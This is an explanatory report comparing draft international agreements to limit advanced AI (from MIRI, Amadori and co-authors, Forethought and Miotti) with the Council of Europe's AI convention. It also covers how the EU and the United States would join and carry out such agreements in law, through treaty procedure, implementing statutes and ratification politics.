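MIRI's agreement sets strict rules for what parties do at home but gives them wide discretion in responding to others' violations. If the Executive Council finds that a party has violated the agreement, it can "require" extra monitoring or restrictions and "require" the party to give up AI hardware. It can only "call for" sanctions and "recommend" Protective Actions, which include military force. The finding therefore binds the offender, but every other party decides whether to punish it, through whatever procedure its own law prescribes. In practice this is close to a constitutional-process clause, except that parties have no duty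 to start the process.

An accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to clarify the matter, and it must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's call for an inspection. But the council needs consensus to order an inspection, so the United States and China can each block inspections of their own sites. The same rule seems to let each of them block a finding that it broke the agreement. To partly offset this, each country runs its own verification and receives everything the technical body collects.

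The agreement fixes one response to non-party states in advance. Article VI contains a "presumption of denial" for sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to them, so the parties do not have to decide on an embargo after each offence. Almost every other response is optional. A party satisfies Article I by not obstructing other parties' reasonable measures, and under Article X parties are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous AI work in non-party states. MIRI has argued that such an agreement can be effective without worldwide adoption if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. If that is right, the agreement's effectiveness depends mainly on the presumption against chip sales, and it matters less that parties may decline the optional measures.

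In the earlier version, each party "shall assist, or not impede" measures against ASI in non-party states. MIRI changed this to "assists, or does not impede" in the later version, and dropped "shall" from many other duties too. Diplomats often avoid the word in documents they do not want to be legally binding, so a reluctant government might try to argue that the later version does not bind it. That argument would probably fail, since the text still has parties, an entry into force and several uses of "shall".

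Article XII of MIRI's proposed agreement lets each party decide whether to attack an AI project that violates the agreement. A party with "credible evidence" that anyone, member or not, is working towards ASI in violation of the agreement may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. Unless time is short, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish a statement that identifies its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The Executive Council reviews the action, but the party does not need its prior permission. MIRI addresses force because it thinks states that grasp the danger might attack AI projects even without an agreement, and it hopes an agreement would avert such conflicts.

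Article XII does have one automatic effect. If one government decides to strike in a Protective Action, and the strike meets the article's tests of necessity and proportion, other parties may not respond with reprisals or sanctions. A parliament that thought the strike reckless could condemn it, but if it imposed sanctions, its country would be in breach unless the strike had failed those tests.

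MIRI's explanations of this design are not fully consistent. In its notes on Article XII, it calls deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". Yet in the same month MIRI argued that deterrence cannot deal with the threat of ASI, because some powerful actors are too captivated by the prospect of winning the race, and that societies must make it impossible for them to succeed. Its leading example of a coalition to do this is the Allies of the Second World War. In January 1942 each Allied government pledged its full resources, military or economic, against the Axis powers with which it was at war. Parties to MIRI's agreement promise much less, since they may stay out of any action against a state that ignores the ban.

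Miotti's draft has no equivalent of Article XII. Parties must investigate credible threats of dangerous development and report suspected cases to the UN Security Council, but the text sets no penalty. The United States and China each have a veto there, so either could block a penalty against itself.

### Penalties in unison

The closest modern equivalent of the League's Article 16 is a proposal by Amadori and co-authors for an agreement among middle powers, countries that cannot win a race to ASI and cannot stop the United States or China alone. Amadori and co-authors argue that such a country may currently have to ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty, a bet they call the "Vassal's Wager".

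Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. The agreement would define red lines in AI research and set a penalty for crossing each one. As a country outside the verification system pursued more dangerous work, members would move together from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation. The proposal would require these economic penalties, but would only permit members to claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases.

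The main argument for fixing penalties this way is that a government planning a forbidden project can know the penalty in advance. A common schedule also spreads the risk of retaliation, because if thirty countries cut off trade on the same day under the same clause, the target cannot easily single out the one that led the effort.

To act together, members would need a single finding that somebody had crossed a red line. If each member judged the facts for itself, as League of Nations members did after 1921, penalties would start on different dates or not at all. Each member would also need laws that let ministers cut trade without a new vote. Several League members lacked such laws in 1935.

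The agreement would activate only once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Amadori and co-authors think a group this size could put real pressure on a superpower and could be assembled without one. The threshold also protects early signatories, who would not have to antagonise anyone while the group was weak. On recent figures, the European Union and India together would meet both thresholds, though only narrowly on GDP, while the Union alone would fall far short on population. Amadori and co-authors hope that each new member would then attract others, until each superpower could badly weaken its rivals by joining.

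A superpower might respond by pressing the members one by one. The United States would not have to break the whole coalition if separate threats and offers could persuade a few governments to defect early. Amadori and co-authors accept that the first version of their proposal does not address this. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect, but they think the coalition ultimately depends on governments being deeply convinced of the danger, including that of permanent domination by a superpower.

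This objection applies to both designs, though at different moments. If each penalty needed a parliamentary vote, a superpower would have a new opportunity to lobby every time somebody crossed a red line. If penalties were automatic, it would have to make the bigger demand that a government break or leave the agreement. Still, a government that cannot bear the cost of an embargo may not impose it, much as Mexico ignored the Rio Treaty vote on Cuba. Amadori and co-authors also concede that a superpower that believes ASI is within reach might accept even complete isolation for a while in exchange for total victory.

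Forethought's plan has a fixed penalty too, but members have to vote before it applies. A country outside the project is in "good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission and has not attacked members. It then receives a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it loses its good standing, it loses these benefits and all AI-related trade. Members vote in proportion to their equity, and a two-thirds majority decides whether a country is in good standing, as well as other enforcement questions.

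The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founding members (Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea) would hold 15% between them. No group could reach two-thirds without the United States, while the nine founders together would have 67%, just over two-thirds. The plan reserves another 10% for countries in good standing and offers the last 23% to other buyers, including companies, which get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project left their shares out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could cut a country off from AI trade on its own. Forethought's outline would prevent this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founding members for major decisions, but the draft treaty text omits that condition. The omission may be a mistake, since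 Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

Under the text, member governments have nothing left to decide about the trade ban after the vote. A single vote settles the facts for everyone, but it also lets the United States block any finding.

The founding countries could also respond without a vote. Forethought proposes putting half of the project's data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres in case the United States tries to take full control. National law would determine whether a prime minister had to consult parliament before using the switch, but the switch would work even without that consultation.

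### The drafts side by side

None of the four treaty texts requires a national vote before a response, so the last column of the table mostly shows what a state's own law would require before the state could do what each draft calls for.

| Draft | Triggering event | Who finds it | Who decides the response | National step required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement and If Anyone Builds It | Training run above the limits on a party's territory | The party that discovers it | Nobody: the party must halt the run | Legal power to stop the run |
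| MIRI's agreement | Violation by a party | Executive Council (United States and China) | The council on monitoring and hardware; each state on sanctions and force | Each state's usual procedure, if it chooses to act |
| MIRI's agreement and If Anyone Builds It | Work towards ASI by anyone, in violation of the limits | Any party with "credible evidence" | That party, with review by the council | Its own procedure for using force or other measures |
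| Amadori and co-authors | Crossing of a red line outside the verification system | The coalition, in a single finding (implied) | Nobody: the penalty is fixed and applies in unison | Sanctions laws passed in advance |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Unacceptable risk in AI development above a compute threshold | AI Safety Institutes, through audits | The institutes, which can order a pause | A law that lets the institutes stop a company |
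| Forethought | Unapproved run above 10^27 FLOP, or an attack on a member, by a non-member | Project members, by two-thirds of votes | Trade ban fixed; enforcement by two-thirds of votes | Trade restrictions under national law |
| Miotti | Suspected development of highly dangerous AI | The state that suspects it | Each state at home; the UN Security Council for any joint response | National regulations and a tested emergency plan |

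## How does the Council of Europe's AI convention leave regulation to national law?

Governments have not yet adopted any of these drafts, but they have negotiated and signed a binding treaty on AI that leaves much more to national law than they do. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024. The convention is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations.

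The convention governs what each party does about AI at home, for instance when a welfare office uses software to decide on benefits or an employer uses it to sort job applications. Each party must protect people's rights, but its own institutions decide whether to do so by statute, regulation or a milder measure. The convention sets no training threshold and has no clause on how parties should respond when someone else breaks a rule.

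### How an obligation is built

For most duties, the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) names a result, such as accountability for the harm that AI systems do, and requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures to achieve it. Under Article 6, each party carries out the convention's principles "in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system".

The word "maintain" means that a state need not pass a new law if its existing laws already produce the result. According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued alongside the convention, existing measures may suffice as well as new ones. These measures need not be laws. A party may rely on guidance, circulars, court rulings or industry agreements that support self-regulation. According to its introduction, the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention, but lawyers will use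 it. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, treats it as a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention.

A legislature that rejects an AI bill does not automatically put its state in breach of the convention, because an older discrimination statute or a ministerial order may serve the same purpose. If nothing does, the state is in breach, and the drafters noted that the convention's references to domestic law do not excuse it. Because the convention uses the word "maintain", a party that relies on an existing law cannot later repeal it without putting something adequate in its place.

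The required results differ in strength, depending on the verb.

| Article | Wording | What a party owes |
|---|---|---|
| 15(1), safeguards for people whose rights AI significantly affects | "shall ensure" | The result itself |
| 9, accountability for harm | "measures to ensure" | Measures that achieve the result |
| 5(1), protection of democratic institutions | "measures that seek to ensure" | A genuine attempt |
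| 12, reliability of AI systems | "as appropriate, measures to promote" | Whatever the party reasonably considers appropriate |
| 13, supervised test environments | "is called upon to enable" | Little more than consideration |

Even Article 15(1), the firmest of these provisions, applies only where an AI system "significantly" affects human rights, and the explanatory report leaves it to each party to examine whether a given system does.

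The convention gives parties the most discretion over bans. Under Article 16(4), each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that "it considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This wording resembles "as it deems necessary" in the North Atlantic Treaty. A party must make the assessment, but it may conclude in good faith that no ban is needed. One country could ban live facial recognition in its streets while its neighbour allowed it after an assessment, and both would have complied.

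A federal state may reserve the right to take on obligations only as far as its division of powers allows. The convention still binds the central government. Where a subject belongs to the provinces and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the central government need only inform them of the convention's provisions, recommend those provisions and encourage the provinces to act. The convention permits no other reservation.

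### The choice over private companies

Under Article 3, a party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For all other private actors, the party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

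Three signatories have declared their approach so far. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies, Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, and the EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets rules for AI systems on the European market. The other signatories, including the United States and Britain, can wait until they ratify to declare theirs.

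Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, partly because the explanatory report describes the duty towards companies so broadly. The duty does not necessarily require legislation, and voluntary measures may count. The choice probably still matters in some cases, because a party that applies the principles to companies takes on specific duties, such as ensuring that people get enough information to contest a decision in which AI played a substantial part, while a party that chooses other measures can argue that a code of conduct is enough.

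A party may also amend its declaration at any time, so a new government could move from legal duties to voluntary codes without leaving the convention. It would still have to meet its existing human rights obligations. The drafters expected movement in the other direction, with parties that begin with other measures developing their approach as they regulate the private sector more.

### One principle, two sets of laws

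Article 8 is a good test of how far national laws can diverge. It requires measures to ensure that "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" are in place, including for identifying AI-generated content.

Alta passes an AI statute. Anyone who sells an image or video generator must build in a watermark, a signal in the output that software can recognise. Every public office must list its AI systems in a public register and tell applicants which factors a system used. A new agency carries out inspections and can impose fines. Alta declares that it will apply the convention's principles to companies.

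Brava passes no new law. Its cabinet orders ministries by circular to document their AI systems and open them to the existing data protection authority. For companies, it relies on an old consumer law against deceptive selling and on a labelling code that the largest firms have signed voluntarily. It declares that it will take other appropriate measures.

If a small firm that never signed the code sells a video generator that doesn't label its output, Alta's agency can fine the firm on the first day. In Brava, the firm has probably done nothing unlawful. If an advertiser there uses the generator to fake a doctor's endorsement, the consumer authority can pursue the advertiser, but the generator stays on sale.

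Brava can still reasonably argue that it complies. The explanatory report lists codes of practice, data protection authorities and consumer protection agencies among the possible forms of oversight, and it makes labelling subject to the available technology and its proven effectiveness. The argument is weakest on the word "requirements", because a voluntary code is not obviously a requirement. But Brava undertook only to address the risks that ordinary companies create, not to apply Article 8 to them. Its case would be weaker if its ministries ignored the circular, because Article 8 applies to them in full, or if the large firms abandoned the code and the government did nothing.

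### What the convention leaves out

Under Article 3(4), matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the convention, with no conditions. The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from all of the organisation's work.

The exemption for national security has more conditions. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, so the exemption can cover a private firm that analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence agency. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. The convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers dual-use systems when they are intended for purposes other than national security.

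Deciding which activities qualify for the convention's national security exemption can be difficult. A system that tracks people near a border, for example, might protect national security or only enforce immigration rules. Each state party makes that judgement first, and the convention gives no court or committee the power to overrule it.

The third carve-out, for research, matters most to people worried about advanced AI. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. MIRI's draft would restrict a training run before it begins, whereas under the convention a company could generally train a model of any size before the main duties applied. Two rules still affect development, though neither would stop a training run. Once a model is available, its design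 and development must in principle comply as well, according to the explanatory report. Parties must also exchange information, as appropriate, about serious risks that emerge in research.

### Reports and meetings, but no court

Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of their representatives, within two years of joining and then periodically. The reports cover what the party has done about public authorities and companies. The Conference decides their format and can make non-binding recommendations. It has no fixed schedule, and the Council of Europe's Secretary General calls it when necessary or when a majority of the parties or the organisation's Committee of Ministers asks.

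Parties must settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. The convention creates no court, inspections or penalties, so a party that believed another was violating it could raise the matter at a meeting and ask for talks.

Most of the supervision is national. Under Article 26, each party must have at least one effective body to oversee compliance, with enough independence, powers, expertise and money. This can be an existing regulator, and the explanatory report allows even a unit inside a government department if it is sufficiently separate from those it oversees. The body checks compliance with the obligations "as given effect by the Parties". Brava's regulator would therefore mainly check whether the ministries followed Brava's own circular, and would have little reason to ask whether the circular was too weak.

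Each party can also block amendments to the convention, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. Under MIRI's agreement, by contrast, two governments could amend the text for everyone. A party can leave the convention with a little over three months' notice, without giving a reason.

### How the European Union joined

The EU is not a nation, but it has its own equivalent of a national procedure for joining a treaty. The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states' governments meet, is a different body from the Council of Europe. It authorised signature on 28 August 2024. European Commission vice-president Věra Jourová signed for the EU when the convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September, Eunews reported. The signature was subject to later "conclusion", the EU's term for its final approval of a treaty.

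On 3 June 2025, the European Commission asked the Council of the EU to approve the treaty (*Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). The European Parliament had to consent first, and it could accept or reject the treaty but not amend it. Two of its committees recommended acceptance in late January 2026 (Szczepanski, *Council of Europe AI Convention*, 2026). The full Parliament consented on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

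The Council adopted its decision on 21 April. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

The EU becomes a party to the convention, but its member states do not. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) explains that the convention overlaps so heavily with the AI Act and other EU legislation that only the EU has the power to conclude it. The parliaments of the 27 member states therefore have no ratification to approve. The member states also have little choice in how to implement the convention, because the decision requires the EU to do so "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. Polish legislators' remaining freedom, for example, depends mainly on the AI Act, whose rules generally apply directly in every member state.

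The EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for that purpose. To keep the Commission from addressing the subject through the convention, the Council told it to "refrain from discussing or taking any position" on national security uses of AI at the Conference of the Parties. This instruction is in the fourth recital, one of the numbered reasons at the start of the decision. The recital goes slightly further than the treaty by describing such uses as excluded from the convention's scope, since Article 3(2) only releases a party from the duty to apply the convention to them.

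Suppose Norway proposed that parties to the convention explain how they decide which AI systems count as protecting national security. The Commission, which speaks for the EU, would have to stay out of the discussion. Each member state may send one representative in the EU's delegation, but none of them is a party with its own seat. The 27 member states might therefore have no voice on the national security exemption, which is the exemption that most needs outside scrutiny.

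The Council also wants the EU to have 27 votes at the Conference, one for each member state. The parties must adopt the rules of procedure by consensus, so any one of them could block this. If the EU doesn't get its 27 votes, the Commission should propose that the member states join alongside it, which would again require national ratification.

### Who has signed and who has ratified

The convention was not in force in October 2026, when the Dutch government's official Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The Council of Europe (2026) also reported 21 signatories when Albania signed in June.

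| Group | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | None |
| Other states | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |
| International organisation | European Union | European Union, 15 May 2026 |

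The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. Four more ratifications are needed. After the fifth, three months must pass, and the convention then takes effect on the first day of the following month. A fifth ratification on 10 January 2027 would bring it into force on 1 May.

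The EU's decision to join alone makes it harder to reach the three ratifications required from Council of Europe members. All 27 EU countries are members, and as things stand none of them will ratify separately, so the three must come from the other 19. All of those except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have signed. The United States and Britain must each complete a domestic procedure before they can ratify.

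In August 2025, Britain and Norway had signed the convention but not ratified it, and France does not appear on the official list at all. Some websites report a different history. Werner (2024) updated *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* that month to say that all three countries had ratified the convention and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025.

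### Does the convention add anything?

Critics object that a state can join the convention and change almost nothing. The drafters partly concede this in the explanatory report, which says they did not intend any provision to create new human rights obligations. They wanted parties to apply their existing obligations to AI.

Stoyanova's comparison of the published versions shows that earlier drafts were more demanding. The first, from June 2022, applied to both public and private actors and gave individuals rights such as access to relevant records, human review of decisions, and being told that they were dealing with an AI system. In July 2023 the negotiators dropped the direct regulation of companies and most of these rights. That version kept a right to know that one is interacting with AI and, where appropriate, an option to deal with a person instead. Under the final text, each party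 "shall seek to ensure" that people are notified, as appropriate for the context, but there is no option to deal with a person.

Civil society groups blamed the participation of non-member states, especially the United States. This is plausible, but nobody outside the negotiations can properly check it. When Stoyanova asked for the preparatory documents in 2025, the secretariat replied that neither the documents nor the positions of individual states were public.

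Before the negotiations began, the Council of Europe's expert committee on AI argued in a 2020 feasibility study, which Stoyanova summarises, that more states would agree to be bound by a framework of broad principles. It added that detailed rules might be premature and that rigid ones might obstruct innovation. The signatories give some support to the argument about participation, since they include the United States, Japan and three other countries outside the Council of Europe. But those five have signed but not ratified the convention, and there is no stricter version for comparison. The convention has only one ratification after two years, which is weak evidence that broad principles made states willing to be bound.

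Stoyanova separately argues that abstract duties need not be weak. Parties must keep AI activities consistent with human rights law, which can oblige a state to protect people from private companies as well as from its own officials. Courts could also use the convention's principles to develop that law. The argument is most convincing for members of the Council of Europe, whose residents can complain to the European Court of Human Rights. The court has no jurisdiction over Japan or the United States.

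How much the convention adds depends on what rules a party already had. A country with no rules on AI would have to make modest but real changes. It would need to arrange for risk assessments and for records that let people contest decisions, and find an independent body to supervise both. The EU, the only party to have ratified, had very little left to do because its AI Act already covered most of this.

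## What must governments do to join and carry out an AI agreement?

The EU needed almost no new law to join the Council of Europe's AI convention. A cap on AI training would require much more, because neither the United States nor China has a law limiting the size of the models companies may train. Those two countries matter most, since their companies build the most capable models and MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives each of them a veto. Britain is a useful comparison because its government can ratify a treaty without winning a vote in Parliament, but usually can't enforce one on companies without an Act of Parliament.

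### Three American routes

"Treaty" has a narrower meaning in American usage than in international law. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) reserves the word for an agreement that two-thirds of the Senate approve and the President then ratifies. Other binding agreements are called "executive agreements" and, by common estimates, make up more than 90% of the total. MIRI calls its draft an "agreement", which leaves open whether the United States would join by treaty or by executive agreement.

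A treaty in the narrow sense needs 67 votes if all 100 senators take part, and the House of Representatives does not vote on it. The Senate can attach conditions, and the President cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. Some conditions change the United States' obligations, as Lodge's reservation would have done in 1919. Others state how the Senate interprets a provision, or require the President to report or certify something.

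The second route is a law passed by both houses. It needs only simple majorities to pass, though under the Senate's usual rules most bills need 60 votes to end debate. Congress can approve a finished text, as it did with the North American trade agreement of 2020, or authorise the President in advance. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the executive make data-sharing agreements with foreign governments that meet set standards. A similar law for AI might let the President join any agreement that caps training, provided that China also joins and accepts inspections. The same law could also ban training runs above the cap, so Congress would not need to pass a separate law to enforce the agreement.

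Lawyers disagree about whether this second route can support an arms control agreement. Among the scholars the Congressional Research Service cites, John Yoo argues that alliances and arms control require a two-thirds vote in the Senate, while Louis Henkin called approval by both houses a complete alternative to the treaty process. No court has settled the question. Past practice supports Henkin's view, because in 1972 Congress used a joint resolution to approve a five-year freeze on missile launchers that President Nixon had agreed with the Soviet Union. The arms control statute of 1961 also allowed either route.

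The US President can also conclude some agreements alone. This power is firmest where the Constitution gives the President sole authority over the subject, such as recognising foreign governments. The President used it to conclude the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. For AI, a President could probably agree to share intelligence about foreign data centres or to open a hotline for accidents. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 seems to bar the President from agreeing to militarily significant limits on the armed forces' own AI systems without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress.

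Some scholars, including Harold Hongju Koh, a former chief lawyer of the State Department, argue that the President can join an agreement without specific authorisation if existing law already lets the President carry it out, domestic law stays the same and Congress has not objected. The Obama administration made similar arguments for the Paris Agreement on climate change. Critics reply that every agreement must rest on the Constitution, an earlier treaty or an act of Congress. Even if Koh is right, his argument could support a joint embargo on chips, because the executive already controls chip exports, but not a ban on training AI in the United States.

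### "Undertakes to comply"

A Texas court sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, to death for murder. A 1963 treaty required the authorities to tell him that he could ask for his consulate's help, but nobody did. Mexico sued, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that Medellín and 50 other Mexicans were entitled to a review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush directed state courts to give effect to the ruling, but the Texas courts refused.

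In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court relied heavily on a phrase in the UN Charter, which says each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court of Justice's decisions in cases to which it is a party. The majority read this as a promise that the political branches would act later, not as a law for judges to apply. A treaty is self-executing only if it conveys that intention and the United States ratifies it on that basis. Medellín therefore could not use the international ruling in a Texas court.

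The U.S. Supreme Court also rejected Bush's order, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. The Court applied a scheme that Justice Robert Jackson devised in 1952, when the Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Under that scheme, a President has the most power when acting with Congress's authority, uncertain power when Congress is silent, and the least power when acting against its will. Congress had never voted against Bush's order, but the majority placed it in the weakest category. The majority reasoned that ratifying a treaty as non-self-executing leaves Congress to convert it into domestic law, and so implicitly forbids the President to do it alone.

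The AI drafts use similar language. In Miotti's text, each state "undertakes to prohibit" the largest systems, which is very close to the phrase that failed in 2008 to give a treaty direct effect in American courts. Parties to MIRI's draft promise to enact statutes. A constitutional-process clause would make direct effect even less likely, because it states that national institutions must still act. A company could then keep training above the limit while the United States was in breach, and no judge could stop it under the treaty alone. The President could still comply by other lawful means, such as existing powers over exports.

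An implementing law is not permanent. According to *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, Congress may override an earlier treaty in domestic law, though this puts the United States in breach of the treaty internationally. Courts therefore try hard to read the statute and the treaty as consistent.

### Which parts of an AI limit need a new law?

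A chip embargo needs the least new legislation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already lets the executive restrict exports for national security, and the Commerce Department has applied such controls to advanced chips bound for China since October 2022. MIRI's draft includes a presumption against chip sales, which the United States could begin to apply by regulation.

No federal statute clearly lets an official forbid a company's training run at home because of its size. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, that made companies report runs above 10^26 FLOP. The order banned none of them, and President Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. Trump issued a different AI order in 2026. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) complains that this order set up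 the framework for a workable system without making it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Both criticisms are reasons to pass a statute. Prison sentences would certainly need one, because American lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself. A treaty cannot appropriate money either, so Congress would have to fund the inspectors.

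Inspections raise a constitutional problem too. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant to enter a business that refuses them. A law on data centres would therefore have to specify which judge issues the warrant and on what evidence. It would also need rules on trade secrets, since an inspector might see code worth billions of dollars. Under MIRI's draft, a Chinese inspector in an American data centre could refuse to let a medium-sized training run begin. Congress might include that power in a licensing system, but a company would surely challenge it, and case law gives little guidance on how the courts would rule.

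A treaty body's later decisions do not automatically become American law. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that judges could not enforce decisions that the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, had made after the United States ratified it. One of its reasons was that enforcing them would let an international body make American law. An emergency cut in MIRI's training ceiling would therefore bind the United States at once, but it would not bind American companies unless Congress had already told a regulator to adopt such changes.

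Restrictions on publishing research are the hardest part, because the First Amendment protects speech and neither a treaty nor a statute can override the Constitution. In a famous near-precedent from 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on it. A narrow ban, such as one on publishing the details of a method for disabling a model's safeguards, might survive a court challenge, but a ban covering a whole branch of algorithm research would be much harder to defend, even if two-thirds of the Senate had approved it.

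### Twenty-eight conditions on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is probably the best guide to how the United States would handle an AI treaty, because it also applies to private companies and allows foreign inspections. Under Article VII, each party must "in accordance with its constitutional processes, adopt the necessary measures" to carry out its obligations.

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. Its supporters called off a vote in September 1996 because they lacked the votes. The Senate consented on 24 April 1997, by 74 votes to 26, five days before the convention entered into force. The deadline helped because a country outside the convention would have had no seat on its governing council and would have faced limits on trade in some chemicals, so the American chemical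 industry lobbied for ratification. A ban on selling advanced chips to countries outside an AI agreement might also encourage ratification, though more in countries that buy the chips than in the United States, whose companies design most of them.

The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It struck out five others, including one that would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify. One of the 28 barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis, and another required a search warrant when an owner refused entry. A third required American delegates to attend and vote at every amendment conference, so that no amendment could take effect without US approval. Senators who cared that much about amendments would be unlikely to accept MIRI's rule, which lets the American and Chinese council members rewrite the agreement for everyone,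 unless changes had to be submitted to the Senate for approval.

Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, as part of a large spending bill. For the eighteen months before that, the government had no adequate power to make private companies declare their chemicals or admit inspectors. The Commerce Department took another fourteen months to issue its rules, and international inspectors entered their first American commercial plant in May 2000. The convention required declarations about industry by a date in 1997, which the United States missed by about three years. The constitutional-process clause may excuse slow lawmaking, but it probably does not excuse missing a deadline that the treaty sets separately.

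The 1998 law also lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security interests, which the convention does not allow. A government can shield sensitive equipment during a surprise inspection, but only the governing council can stop one, by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. Congress in effect authorised a breach in advance. This did little damage in practice, because no country requested a surprise inspection in the convention's first quarter-century. A similar exemption could do more damage to an AI treaty, because inspections would be routine and data centres that train frontier models may hold far more military and intelligence secrets than a civilian chemical plant does.

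### The test-ban vote

On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. Clinton was still President and Republicans still controlled the Senate, as in 1997. The chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee had held the treaty back for two years before the leadership scheduled a vote at short notice. Before the vote, 62 senators signed a letter asking to postpone it. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might need tests of its own to keep its weapons reliable. Senators would also object to an AI agreement on the grounds that other countries could hide training runs.

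The Senate could keep the United States out of either treaty, but only the test ban's terms let it block the treaty for other countries. The chemical weapons treaty needed any 65 ratifications and already had them, so senators were deciding only whether the United States would join. The test ban cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, including the United States, so the Senate's refusal helped keep it out of force for everyone. Clinton's government announced that it would still respect its duties as a signatory, and the country carried out no nuclear explosions in the 25 years after the vote. If an AI treaty requires US ratification to enter into force, it cannot start without its most important party, but 34 senators can stop it for every country.

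### Washington in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, which makes AI legislation more likely. An ordinary law still needs President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, a share neither party has held since the 1960s, so it would need votes from both parties.

Trump's statements on regulating AI have been mixed. In September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called at the UN for global cooperation, and ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that the President "rejects" a global approach on the country's behalf. In early November, Reuters reported Trump saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told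 foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A mutual limit with China would at least address the worry about falling behind, because it would hold back both countries, but nothing Trump said that autumn was an offer to negotiate one.

The most ambitious bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the bill would ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), pause advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison or, for companies, dissolution. The bill's definition of ASI includes systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban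 would cover systems well short of what most researchers call ASI.

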